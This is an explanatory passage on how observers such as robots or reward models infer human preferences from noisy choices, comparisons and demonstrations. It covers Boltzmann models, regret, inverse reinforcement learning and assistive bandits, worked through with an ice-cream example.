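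How much a choice reveals also depends on the stakes. If Harriet had bought vanilla, with β = 0.2, the probability that she likes durian would have fallen to 0.125, a slightly larger change than the rise to 0.84 when she bought durian. A durian lover would lose 10 units by buying vanilla, whereas someone who dislikes durian would lose only 8 by buying it. Under the Boltzmann model, mistakes that lose more are less likely, so buying vanilla is stronger evidence of her preference. If the error rate were constant, the two purchases would be equally informative.

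### The scale problem

Robbie knew in advance how much each flavour would be worth to Harriet in either case. Usually an observer has to infer the utilities as well, and choices alone cannot separate them from β. In the formula, β and utility appear only as a product, so a β of 0.2 with durian worth 10 gives the same probabilities as a β of 0.1 with durian worth 20. If Harriet buys durian on 88 percent of a great many visits, Robbie can work out that

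β × (u(durian) − u(vanilla)) = ln(0.88 / 0.12) ≈ 2

A person who picks durian may mildly prefer it and choose carefully, or strongly prefer it and choose carelessly. Watching her choose from the same options on more visits would only give a more precise estimate of the strength of her preference multiplied by how carefully she chooses.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, therefore set β to 1 in most of their work, so any effect of β is included in the scale of the learned rewards. This does no harm if a machine only has to find the best option for Harriet, because rescaling her utilities doesn't change which option is best. It matters if the machine has to weigh her utility against someone else's, because a careful chooser would then look like a person with stronger desires. Prices can help in part. If Robbie sees how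 often Harriet buys durian at different prices, Robbie can estimate what durian is worth to her in money, but not how much the money matters to her. A prior on β can also settle the scale, but the scale is then determined by the prior rather than by her choices.

Harriet's mistakes can show how strongly she prefers one flavour to another. If she always chose the flavour she preferred, her choices would reveal only the order of her preferences, because any utility function with the same order would predict the same choices, as Benavoli and colleagues point out. If she sometimes buys the flavour she likes less, Robbie can use the frequency of these mistakes to infer how close the two flavours are, but only by assuming that she makes more mistakes when they are closer. With a constant error rate of 12 percent, she would buy durian on 88 percent of visits whether she preferred it slightly or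 enormously.

### Reward models and posteriors

Developers of chatbots apply the pairwise formula on a large scale. People read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A neural network called a *reward model* then learns to give each response a score r, usually with β set to 1. For each comparison, the training program computes

loss = −ln P(chosen over rejected) = ln(1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))))

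The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, which is equivalent to guessing by coin flip, and it approaches zero as the chosen response's score rises further above the other's. The program adjusts the network to minimize the average loss, which means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The developers then train the chatbot to write responses that score highly.

This procedure usually produces one best estimate instead of a posterior, so it loses information about uncertainty. After Harriet chooses one durian cone, Robbie's best guess is that she likes durian, whether the probability that she does is 0.61 or 0.9997. A machine that kept only the best guess would bring her durian in both cases, even though in the first there is a 39 percent chance that she dislikes it.

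Gaussian-process methods keep the posterior. A *Gaussian process* is a prior over whole utility functions. It gives the utilities of any set of options a joint normal distribution, with higher correlations between similar options. If Harriet chooses durian ice cream, the estimate of her utility for durian cake therefore rises too. Combining this prior with Thurstone's formula yields an estimate and a margin of uncertainty for every option, including ones that nobody has compared. The exact posterior is lopsided, so programs either approximate it with a normal distribution or draw samples from it. The main drawback is computing time, which Benavoli notes grows with the cube of the amount of data, although approximations can reduce this to linear growth.

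Benavoli and colleagues tested what difference the posterior makes with 1,000 simulated people, each of whom gave a machine 30 noisy comparisons. The machine could carry out its own proposal, leave things as they were, or let the person decide. When it kept only a best estimate of the person's preferences, it never let the person decide. Its calculation treated one option as certainly better and allowed for the person's mistakes, so handing over the decision could only make the expected outcome worse. Machines with even a rough approximation of the posterior sometimes let the person decide.

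### Judging clips of behaviour by regret

When people compare clips of behaviour, the observer has to define a clip's utility. Most researchers have used the sum of the rewards in the clip. Suppose Robbie is fetching Harriet's ice cream and each step has a reward of −1. Harriet watches one clip in which Robbie takes two steps towards the counter and another in which he takes two steps away from it. Both clips have a summed reward of −2, so the pairwise formula gives Harriet a probability of ½ of choosing each, though she would presumably prefer the one in which Robbie walks towards the counter.

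Knox and colleagues propose that people judge clips by *regret*, which measures how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. Let V*(s) be the highest total reward that one can expect from state s onwards. If actions have certain results,

regret = V*(start) − (summed reward in the clip + V*(end))

If Robbie starts five steps from the counter, V*(start) is −5. Two steps towards it leave three to go, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. Two steps away leave seven to go, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. If the utility is negative regret and β = 1, Harriet prefers the better clip with probability 0.98. When results depend on chance, the regret of an action depends on its expected result, so buying an overpriced lottery ticket is a bad decision even if the ticket wins.

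To find out how people judge clips, Knox and colleagues taught participants a game in which a delivery van gains 50 dollars for reaching its destination, loses 50 for hitting a sheep and usually pays a little for each move. Fifty people who understood the game gave 1,812 preferences between pairs of short clips. Because the researchers had set the rewards, they could calculate the summed reward and regret of every clip. The average loss in predicting the preferences was 0.69 for coin flipping, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret. These losses mean that the models assigned a typical answer probabilities of 50, 54 and 57 percent. Regret predicted people's answers better than summed reward did, but most of the variation in those answers remains unexplained.

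Regret also has a theoretical advantage. A reward function is *identifiable* if unlimited data of a given kind would be enough to recover it, up to differences that do not affect which behaviour is best. If choices depend on summed reward, the reward function may not be identifiable. The clips in each pair are equally long, so adding 2 to the reward of every step raises both sums equally and leaves Harriet's answers unchanged. But Robbie would then gain 1 for each step instead of losing 1, and would do best to wander around the market for ever. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always identify the best behaviour. In their experiment, rewards learned with the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often when there were few comparisons, though both models succeeded when there were many.

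The regret model assumes that people can recognise good behaviour, which is harder outside a small game with published rewards. How people judge also depends on the question they are asked. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) used a similar game and changed only the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved answers significantly towards summed reward. Asking which path reflected better decision-making made little difference, perhaps because people already leaned towards regret. Each question had only nine participants, but in a separate experiment, training people to use either measure had a clear effect. An observer who wants a reliable sensor model can therefore adjust either the question or the model so that the two match.

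Regret compares an action with the best possible continuation, but people may not expect the machine to achieve it. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) showed 46 participants a video of a self-driving car driving well and another 46 a video of it crashing. Everyone then compared faster and more cautious clips. Those who had seen the crash preferred caution more often. The effect was small (p = 0.015), and neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video. Still, it suggests that people can prefer a slower clip because they doubt the car's ability, not because they dislike speed.

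According to *SP3O* (2026), most work on learning from comparisons of behaviour still assumes that people judge by summed reward. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) points out that if people instead judge by regret, the "reward" learned under this assumption approximates how good each action is relative to the best one. A machine that maximises it can still behave optimally, even though it is not the person's actual reward. For chatbots the two assumptions mostly coincide, because training usually treats a whole response as a single step.

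### Choices that depend on the other options

Under the Boltzmann model, the odds of choosing x over y are exp(β (u(x) − u(y))), whatever else is on offer. Luce took this property, known as *independence from irrelevant alternatives*, as an axiom. With β = 0.2, a Harriet who likes durian buys it with probability 0.88. If the shop puts out a second, identical tub of vanilla and Robbie counts it as a separate option, the predicted probability falls to 0.79, which is odd because she has no new flavour to consider. Robbie's conclusions therefore depend on how Robbie lists her options, and they can also be wrong if the list includes options she did not have.

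People also violate the axiom. *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model of Preferential Choice* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a choice between trips to Paris and London, both with free coffee. Suppose 70 percent of people choose Paris and 30 percent London. The travel agent then adds a trip to London without the coffee. Under the Boltzmann model, a new option can only lower the shares of the old ones, but the share choosing London with coffee might rise to 40 percent. Experimenters have found such effects in people's choices between gambles and judgements of what they see, and also in honeybees and jays. If the ice-cream shop began selling squashed durian cones at full price, Harriet might buy more intact ones, and Robbie would wrongly infer that she liked durian more than before.

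De Peuter and colleagues build on the explanation that people have stable utilities but perceive them with noise, whereas some psychologists have concluded that people have no stable preferences. In this explanation, people also compare the options on each attribute, such as price or quality, and make errors in these comparisons at a constant rate. Someone unsure how good the London trip is gets a little evidence in its favour from seeing that it is at least as good as another trip in every respect, so choosing it more often is a reasonable response to uncertainty.

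De Peuter and colleagues tested this model on four datasets of human choices about hotels, alternative-fuel cars, voting districts and rented homes. It predicted new choices better than the Boltzmann model in all four, but reduced the loss by only 1 to 7 percent. An existing model that learns context effects directly from the data did better than both on cars and districts.

The two models differed much more in the utilities they inferred than in their predictions. In the voting-district study, participants chose the more compact of two districts, and small groups also ranked six larger sets. The new model's loss on the choices was only 2 percent lower than the Boltzmann model's, but its utilities agreed much better with the rankings, scoring 0.62 rather than 0.16 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). Good predictions therefore don't guarantee correct utilities. However,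 the participants were judging shapes rather than saying what they wanted, so the difference might be smaller or larger for tastes.

### Forced choices between incomparable options

Some inconsistent choices may not be mistakes. Suppose Harriet cares about flavour and about not annoying the other passengers on the bus home. Durian beats vanilla by 4 units on flavour but loses by 3 on consideration for others. Benavoli and colleagues call two options *incomparable* if each is better by one of the person's utility functions and she has no fixed way of trading off the two utilities. If Harriet must choose anyway, they suppose she puts weight w on one utility and 1 − w on the other, and that w varies between occasions.

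Harriet then buys durian whenever 4w is greater than 3(1 − w), that is, when w is above 3/7. If w averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, this happens on about 76 percent of visits. Now suppose that pistachio beats vanilla by half a unit on both counts. Its average advantage is 0.5, the same as durian's, but she chooses it every time because no weighting favours vanilla. She wavers over durian because her two concerns conflict, but Robbie assumes a single utility function and a fixed β, and so infers that she likes pistachio far more than durian.

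Benavoli and colleagues prove that, when the weight varies only slightly, such choices look almost exactly like choices from Thurstone's model with a different σ for each pair of options. The σ is largest where the utilities conflict most, so a person who follows both of her concerns perfectly looks error-prone to the observer. They conclude that the usual way of collecting comparisons for chatbots, which forces people to pick a response, is "flawed from the start". Their proof assumes a particular way of resolving conflicts, and they did not test how often people's inconsistent answers arise this way. Repeated choices could test this, since Harriet should keep changing her mind about durian but never about pistachio.

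As a remedy, they propose letting people decline to choose and learning several utility functions from the answers. This takes more data, and a refusal can also be ambiguous, because someone may find two options incomparable, equally good or confusing. Knox and colleagues gave their participants separate buttons for "same" and "can't tell", but left the "can't tell" answers out of their analysis.

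## What does a demonstration reveal?

Harriet has to cross the market to reach the ice-cream counter. At a fountain, she can turn left onto a four-step route that goes through mud, or right onto a six-step route that stays dry. Robbie sees her take the dry route and wants to know whether she minds mud. Suppose each step lowers her reward by 1, and the mud lowers it either by a further 4 or not at all. Robbie gives each possibility a prior probability of ½.

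| Possible preference | Total reward, muddy route | Total reward, dry route |
|---|---|---|
| Harriet minds mud | −8 | −6 |
| Harriet does not mind mud | −4 | −6 |

If Robbie treats the walk as a single choice between two routes, the Boltzmann model with β = 1 gives

P(dry | minds mud) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2)) = 0.88

P(dry | does not mind) = 1 / (1 + exp(2)) = 0.12

The probability that Harriet minds mud therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.88. Most demonstrations are harder to interpret, because the person has many possible routes and makes many small decisions along the way. An observer can score either each decision or the whole route, and the two methods sometimes give different conclusions.

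### Scoring each action

Turning left and turning right both cost Harriet one step, so the immediate cost of a turn reveals nothing about why she made it. Ramachandran and Amir therefore score an action by its *Q-value*, which is the reward for the action plus the highest total reward the person can expect afterwards. The probability of action a in state s is then

P(a | s, θ) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

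where the Q-values are those for reward function θ and the sum runs over all the actions available in s. If Harriet minds mud, turning left has a Q-value of −8 and turning right −6. If we ignore the chance that she turns back, she makes only one real decision, so Robbie again arrives at 0.88.

In a larger market, every square may have its own unknown reward, and Robbie cannot list all the possible reward functions. Ramachandran and Amir's program draws a sample of them from the posterior instead:

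1. Start with a random reward function and work out the best policy for it.
2. Propose a small change to the reward of one state.
3. Calculate the Q-values under the proposed rewards. If some action now beats the one in the current policy, update the policy.
4. Multiply the prior probability of the proposed rewards by the probability they give to the observed actions.
5. If this score is higher than that of the current reward function, adopt the proposal. If it is lower, adopt it with a probability equal to the ratio of the two scores. Then return to step 2.

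After many rounds, the program has spent time at each reward function in proportion to its posterior probability. It needs only ratios of scores, so it never has to calculate the sum in the denominator of Bayes' rule. The planning takes a lot of computation, however, because the program may have to solve for new Q-values thousands of times. In *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) reduce this computation by sampling Q-values and calculating the rewards from them, which is much easier.

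A machine that has to act on the posterior can choose the policy that is best for the average reward function. That policy is also best on average over the posterior, because the expected total reward of any fixed policy is a linear function of the rewards. After one dry walk, the average penalty for mud is 0.88 × 4 ≈ 3.5, so if Robbie has to guide Harriet through another market, a dry detour is worthwhile if it adds no more than three steps.

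Ramachandran and Amir assume that the person is always trying to maximise reward and isn't exploring. They also assume that the person follows the same policy throughout, which would be false of someone still finding out which routes they liked.

### Scoring whole routes

The main alternative compares complete trajectories. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe each route by counts of its features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and give each feature a weight. They then look for a probability distribution over routes whose average counts match those of the demonstrations. Many distributions do, so they choose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that favours particular routes no more than the counts require. When actions have certain results, this gives

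P(route) = exp(reward of route) / Σ exp(reward of each possible route)

This is the Boltzmann model with whole routes as the options and β absorbed into the weights. The standard method finds the single best set of weights, but an observer can also use the formula as a sensor model and keep a posterior over the weights.

Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference between the methods with three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch. Scoring whole routes gives each a probability of one third. Scoring actions gives one half to the route that branches off alone and one quarter to each of the others, because the driver first chooses between two roads and only later between the two routes that share a road. Scoring actions also gives the routes different probabilities on the way back from B, although they are equally good in that direction too. In larger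 networks, it may not even make the best route the most probable.

They tested both methods on GPS records of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles. After learning from a fifth of the usable trips, each model predicted the routes of the other 7,403. The most likely route under the whole-route model matched 78.8 percent of the distance driven, compared with 77.3 percent for the action model and 72.4 percent for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route. The whole-route model also assigned the drivers' actual routes nearly three times as much probability as the action model did, on a geometric average. The choice of method made little difference to the accuracy of the most likely route but a large difference to the probabilities, which an observer needs to apply Bayes' rule.

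### Duplicate routes

Scoring whole routes has a weakness of its own. Suppose the market has three dry routes of six steps, which differ only in which side of a stall they pass. Harriet takes one of them. The probability of that particular route is now

1 / (3 + exp(−2)) = 0.32 if she minds mud

1 / (3 + exp(2)) = 0.10 if she does not

The probability that she minds mud rises to only 0.77, instead of 0.88. With more dry routes available, someone who doesn't mind mud is more likely to end up on a dry one by chance, so a dry walk is weaker evidence. If she took the muddy route, the probability would fall to 0.06 instead of 0.12. The action model also gives 0.77 if all the routes separate at the fountain, but 0.88 if the dry routes separate further on. In both methods, the strength of the evidence depends on details of the map that may not matter to Harriet.

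This is the problem of the second tub of vanilla again, but it is harder to avoid here because a continuous space contains endless slight variations on every route. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, propose dividing each route's weight by how crowded its neighbourhood is:

P(route) ∝ exp(reward of route) / Σ s(route, other route)

Here s measures how similar two routes' features are, and the sum includes the route itself. If s is 1 for identical routes and 0 for very different ones, each of the three dry routes has its weight divided by 3. Together they count as one option, so the answer returns to 0.88.

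To see which model describes people better, Bobu and colleagues asked 80 people online to choose a path around an obstacle. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5 percent went left. Other participants saw two extra paths on the right, and 41 percent of them went left. For this group, the Boltzmann model predicted 23 percent and the corrected model 47.5 percent. The group gave only 37 usable answers, but they clearly contradict the idea that people treat every variation as a separate option.

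The correction does not always help. In simulations, each model inferred preferences better when the simulated person followed that model. In tests with a robot arm and real demonstrations, the observer could compare each demonstration only with a random sample of possible movements. When that sample was small, the corrected model usually gave more consistent conclusions from one person's demonstration but less consistent ones from twelve people's demonstrations combined. The observer must also know which features make two routes seem similar to the person.

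### Rewards that behaviour cannot separate

Perhaps Harriet doesn't mind mud but assigns a penalty of 4 to turning left at the fountain. In this market, the left turn is the only way into the mud, so she would avoid the muddy route exactly as often as someone who minds mud. Robbie could not learn which is true from any number of walks there.

If people never made mistakes, the ambiguity would be even worse, since a reward function that is the same everywhere makes every action optimal and so fits any behaviour. Noisy choices carry more information, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly what remains ambiguous when the observer knows β. In their model, a person in state s takes action a with probability

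π(a | s) = exp(β (Q(s, a) − V(s)))

where V(s) is the value of being in state s, and the Q-values allow for the person's own future randomness. The Q-value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(s, a) = (1/β) ln π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

With enough observations, Robbie can learn how often Harriet takes each action and where it leads. But Cao and colleagues prove that putting any function V into this equation yields a reward function that would produce the same behaviour. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards. The action probabilities in each state add up to one, so they provide only n(k − 1) independent facts, leaving n numbers free. In Harriet's case, raising V by 4 for the muddy square moves the penalty from the mud to the turn that leads into it.

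The ambiguity does no harm while the market stays the same, because both reward functions predict the same walks. It matters once someone moves the mud to the right-hand route. Harriet will then turn left with probability 0.998 if she minds mud, but with probability 0.12 if she dislikes left turns. If she turns left, Robbie's probability that she minds mud, rather than left turns, rises from 0.5 to 0.89.

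Cao and colleagues show that the reward function can be recovered up to a constant from two sufficiently different environments, or from two different discount factors in the same environment. The constant does not affect behaviour in their setting, where the sequence of actions never ends. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for whether two environments differ enough. Each environment has its own version of the equation above, with its own unknown V, and both versions must yield the same rewards. This produces a set of linear equations in 2n unknowns. The environments pass the test if the equations have rank 2n − 1, which leaves only the constant undetermined. A second market that differs from the first only in the colour of its stalls would fail.

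An observer who can choose the environments needs fewer demonstrations. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) first have the expert perform in each available environment, then repeatedly pick the environment where a demonstration would reveal most about the parts of the reward function that are still uncertain. They prove that after the first phase the error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that does not depend on how many environments are available.

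In their experiment with 100 small mazes, choosing mazes this way from the start achieved as much with 20 demonstrations as going through the mazes in turn did with 100. The program often picked unsolvable mazes. When walls block every goal, the expert wanders at random, which shows that no ordinary square is better than another. The method has so far run only in small simulated worlds, with experts whose β the program knew. It also cannot learn about a preference that none of the available environments would bring out, so Robbie cannot learn about a preference concerning mud if every market is dry.

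### Demonstrators who all fall short

Both scoring methods assume that good actions are more common than bad ones. This fails when every demonstrator lacks some skill, because the best action may then be rare. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, replace the noise model with a declared limit ε on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible total reward. They keep only the reward functions under which every demonstrator's shortfall is at most ε, so adding a demonstrator can shrink this set but never enlarge it. They prove that the set can shrink towards the reward functions that make the best behaviour optimal even if no demonstrator comes near that behaviour, as long as the demonstrators' different strengths cover enough of the task.

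One test used a grid with 20 portals that move a traveller to another square. Each demonstrator knew how to use just one portal, so 19 of the 20 ignored any given portal. Error was measured by how far the truly best behaviour fell short under the learned rewards. A maximum-entropy method fitted to the pooled data hardly improved, with an error of 0.56 for one demonstrator and 0.55 for twenty. The new method's error fell from 0.39 to 0.04.

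Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a small language model to score answers to arithmetic tasks from five demonstrators, each competent with one of five tools. With the new method, the model scored the correct answer above a nearly correct one in 70 percent of cases on average, compared with 32 percent for the maximum-entropy method, which is worse than guessing.

The drawback is that someone has to supply ε for each demonstrator. Setting this limit too strictly may exclude the true reward function, while setting it too loosely leaves many candidates. The method also doesn't assign probabilities to the remaining candidates, so the program needs another rule to choose among them. Kim and colleagues choose the candidate under which the demonstrators outperform a policy known to be poor by the widest margin.

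### Combining demonstrations with other evidence

Different kinds of evidence can update the same posterior one after another. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) start with demonstrations and then ask the person to compare clips. If the observations are independent given θ, their likelihoods multiply, as they do for separate actions.

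Suppose Robbie thinks the mud might cost Harriet 0, 4 or 8, with equal probability. There is again one dry route, and she takes it. Robbie then shows her two clips, one of the four-step muddy route and one of a ten-step dry detour, and she prefers the muddy route. With β = 1 for both observations, the probabilities change as follows:

| Cost of mud | Prior | After the dry walk | After the comparison |
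|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| 8 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

The walk shows that Harriet would probably take two extra steps to avoid the mud, but it barely distinguishes a mud penalty of 4 from one of 8. The comparison shows that she would probably not take six extra steps. Bıyık and colleagues prove that collecting demonstrations first is more efficient, because the robot can then ask about whatever the demonstrations left unclear, while a demonstration does not depend on what the robot has already learned. The choice of question matters because an answer to a question about two clips carries at most one bit of information.

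Demonstrations and choices each need their own β, since someone may steer a robot arm clumsily but compare videos of it reliably. The two sources may also reflect different preferences. Bıyık and colleagues cite evidence that people want a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do. In that case, multiplying the two likelihoods would average two different reward functions instead of improving the estimate of one.

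*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) extends the approach to almost anything a person does in front of a robot. The observer has to specify the options the person could have chosen and what each option would mean for the robot's behaviour. The Boltzmann model then applies to the rewards of those behaviours.

| What the person does | Options | What each option means for the robot |
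|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates | Every possible trajectory | That trajectory |
| Compares two clips | The two clips | The clip chosen |
| Pushes the robot's arm | Every possible push | The planned movement, bent smoothly to pass through the new position |
| Switches the robot off | Switch it off or do nothing | Stop here, or carry on as planned |
| Gives an instruction | Every available instruction | A random trajectory that fits the instruction |

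Suppose Robbie is fetching Harriet a durian cone and she switches Robbie off. Her utility is 0 if she gets no cone, and if she gets the durian cone it is +10 if she likes durian or −8 if she doesn't. If β is 0.2, switching Robbie off lowers the probability that she likes durian from 0.5 to 0.125, the same drop as when she bought vanilla.

Jeon and colleagues warn that when a person's options are unstated, an observer can easily get them wrong. If Harriet leaves Robbie running because she can't reach the switch, her inaction isn't evidence that she wants durian. If she takes the muddy route because she doesn't know about the dry one, her walk doesn't show that she is indifferent to mud.

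### Acting and teaching

People who know that a robot is learning from them may behave differently. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) distinguishes a *literal* person, who simply pursues the reward, from a *pedagogic* one, who chooses actions that show the robot what the reward is. In the paper's example, a person can reach a goal equally well across grass or along a pavement. If walking on the grass is allowed, a literal person takes each path half the time, while a pedagogic person always crosses the grass to show that it is allowed.

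Suppose the robot initially considers the grass equally likely to be allowed or forbidden, then sees the person take the pavement. If it assumes the person is literal, it assigns probability 2/3 to the grass being forbidden. If it assumes the person is pedagogic, it becomes certain that the grass is forbidden. When the person was teaching, the literal assumption only leaves the robot less confident than it could be. But if the person was acting literally and the grass was allowed, the pedagogic assumption makes the robot certain of the wrong answer.

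Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry holds generally when the person and the robot share the same goal. The proof compares three pairs of combinations:

- With a pedagogic person, a robot that expects teaching does at least as well as a literal robot, because it has the right model.
- With a literal robot, a pedagogic person does at least as well as a literal one, assuming that attempts to teach do not backfire.
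- With a literal person, a literal robot does at least as well as one that expects teaching, again because it has the right model.

These comparisons imply that a literal robot paired with a pedagogic person does at least as well as a robot that expects teaching paired with a literal person. An observer who does not know which kind of person is acting therefore risks less by assuming the person is literal.

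Milli and Dragan then tested the robots on data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved through a grid with three colours of tile. Each colour was either safe or carried a two-point penalty, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. Others knew that a learner would watch them and that they would also receive the learner's points as a bonus. These teachers often visited several safe colours and looped over safe tiles to show that they were safe.

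The robot that expected teaching did worst with people who were not teaching, as the theory predicts. More surprisingly, even with people who were trying to teach, it was slightly less accurate than the literal robot, though the difference was not significant. One reason is that people vary, and the pedagogic model described only 70 percent of the teachers better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixture, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell by ten percentage points to 90 percent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This explains only part of the result, because at 90 percent it would still have beaten the literal robot.

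The pedagogic model also predicted the teachers' moves better than the literal model did, but it did not give better inferences about the rewards. Milli and Dragan prove that this can happen with any sensor model, because a model can become more accurate about details of behaviour that do not help distinguish reward functions. They suggest building robots that are simple enough for people to teach well, instead of robots that rely on a detailed theory of how people teach.

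## What if the person is still finding out what they like?

The sensor models described so far assume that people know their own preferences and make mistakes only in acting on them. But on her first visit to the durian counter, Harriet doesn't yet know whether she likes durian. Robbie sees what she does but not how the durian tasted to her, so Robbie has to infer from her choice how it may have tasted, and then infer her preference from that.

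### Choices before and after an unseen taste

If Harriet has never tasted durian, her buying a durian cone is no evidence of her taste, so Robbie's probability that she likes it should stay at 0.5. If Robbie wrongly assumes that she knows her taste, the Boltzmann model with β = 0.2 raises that probability to 0.84. The purchase alone doesn't show whether she knows her taste, so Robbie would also have to know whether she had eaten durian before.

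Suppose Harriet takes the free spoonful while Robbie isn't looking, and then buys a cone. She buys only after a pleasant taste, so Robbie can infer how the spoonful tasted and reaches the same probability she does, 0.727. If she declines, they both reach 0.222. Her choice cannot make Robbie surer of what she likes than she is, and if she chooses carelessly, Robbie will be less sure. With β = 0.2 applied to her expected utilities, Robbie's probability becomes 0.60 if she buys and 0.38 if she declines.

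Robbie may not know whether Harriet tasted the spoonful. If the chance that she did is one half, and she always acts on her expected utilities, a purchase raises the probability that she likes durian only to 0.58, because she would have bought the cone even without tasting. A refusal still lowers that probability to 0.222, because she would refuse only if she had tasted the spoonful and disliked it.

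Over several visits, the order of her choices matters too. Suppose her first cone is durian, which she has never tasted. It tells her for certain whether she likes durian, and she chooses with β = 0.2 on her second visit. If she buys durian again, the probability that she likes it is 0.84, based entirely on the second purchase. If she switches to vanilla, the probability is 0.125. An observer who thinks she knew her taste all along would arrive at 0.96 and 0.43. The error is larger when she switches, because this observer treats one durian and one vanilla as a near tie, when she tried durian once and then gave it up.

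### What changes of behaviour reveal

*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) gives an example in which a learner reveals more about their preferences than someone who already knows what to do. A person can take action A, which usually produces an apple, or action B, which usually produces a banana. With probability ε the fruits are swapped. An observer sees which fruit appears and wants to know which one the person prefers.

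Someone who understands the set-up and wants apples will favour A. The closer ε is to one half, the less the action affects the result and the less it reveals about what the person wants, until at exactly one half it reveals nothing. A learner starts out knowing nothing about either action, so their first action is uninformative whatever ε is. But if an apple appears, a learner who likes apples becomes more likely to repeat the action, and one who prefers bananas becomes more likely to switch. The second action is therefore equally strong evidence of the learner's preference for every value of ε, including one half.

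To use such evidence, Giles and Chan's program keeps a simulated learner for each candidate reward function. It works through the recorded behaviour as follows:

1. For each candidate, calculate how probable the person's latest actions would be, given what a learner with those rewards would believe by now.
2. Multiply the candidate's probability by this number, as Bayes' rule requires.
3. Work out what rewards the person would have received from those actions if the candidate were true.
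4. Update the simulated learner's beliefs with those rewards, and move on to the next stretch of behaviour.

The third step works because, once the preference is given, the fruit determines the reward. A spoonful of durian can be misleading, so Robbie would also have to average over the tastes Harriet might have had.

Observing a person who is still learning can even resolve some of the ambiguity that Cao and colleagues proved permanent for settled behaviour. Giles and Chan constructed four reward functions that make a person with settled habits act identically, so no amount of watching could distinguish them. When the simulated person was still learning from the rewards, with β = 5, the probability of the true reward function approached 1 within 500 trajectories. Two reward functions can lead to the same habits but give the person different experiences along the way, and a learner's behaviour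 changes in response to those experiences.

In a less contrived test, simulated people crossed a slippery grid of 25 squares with one hole and two squares that carried rewards. Each reward could be any whole number from 0 to 4, which gives 25 candidate reward functions. Learners revealed more about their rewards than settled experts did when both chose noisily (β = 2), but experts revealed more when both chose reliably (β = 10). An expert's choices repeatedly show which route is best, while a learner's changes of course show many smaller things about the routes tried so far.

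### Helping someone who is still learning

Robbie may have to serve Harriet while she is still forming her opinion. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, study this situation with an extension of a standard problem about slot machines. In a *multi-armed bandit*, a player repeatedly pulls one of several arms, each of which pays out at an unknown rate, and tries to collect as much as possible. In the assistive version, each round has three steps:

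1. The person asks for an arm, based on the arms pulled so far and what they paid.
2. The robot sees the request and pulls either that arm or a different one.
3. The person experiences the reward. The robot knows which arm it pulled but never sees the reward.

In ice-cream terms, Harriet names a flavour, Robbie brings that flavour or another, and she eats it out of Robbie's sight.

She could choose by a simple rule called "win-stay, lose-shift". If she enjoyed the last helping, she asks for the same flavour again, and if not, she asks for a different one at random. Alone, she would do badly with this rule. She would abandon a flavour that she enjoys nine times out of ten after a single disappointing helping, and she would keep choosing worse ones on a fixed share of her visits. But if each helping is simply good or bad, Robbie can infer exactly which it was from her next request. Robbie then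 knows as much about how she liked each helping as she does, and can apply the best known strategy for bandits. Chan and colleagues prove that such a team can do as well as an optimal player who sees the rewards directly.

They checked this in simulations with four arms and 50 rounds, where each pull gave a reward of 1 or 0. They measured regret, the expected reward lost by not pulling the best arm every time. With a robot trained to help, the win-stay, lose-shift player had an average regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted player.

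A player who learns more skilfully can be harder to help. In *Thompson sampling*, the player picks each arm with the probability that it is the best one, given the evidence so far. This balances trying new arms against using good ones, but an observer cannot easily tell whether a request reflects a good experience or a random experiment. Across twelve strategies, the team's regret tended to be lower when the player's first five requests carried more information about the best arm (a correlation of −0.82).

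Chan and colleagues also derive a minimum for that information. If there are N arms and the robot pulls a wrong one in round t with probability at most f, the requests up to then must carry at least

(1 − f) log₂ N − 1 bits

about which arm is best. For 16 flavours and an error rate of 5 percent, this comes to 0.95 × 4 − 1 = 2.8 bits. However clever Robbie is, Harriet's requests cannot carry that much until she has tried enough of the flavours, so a good assistant sometimes has to bring her something she did not ask for.

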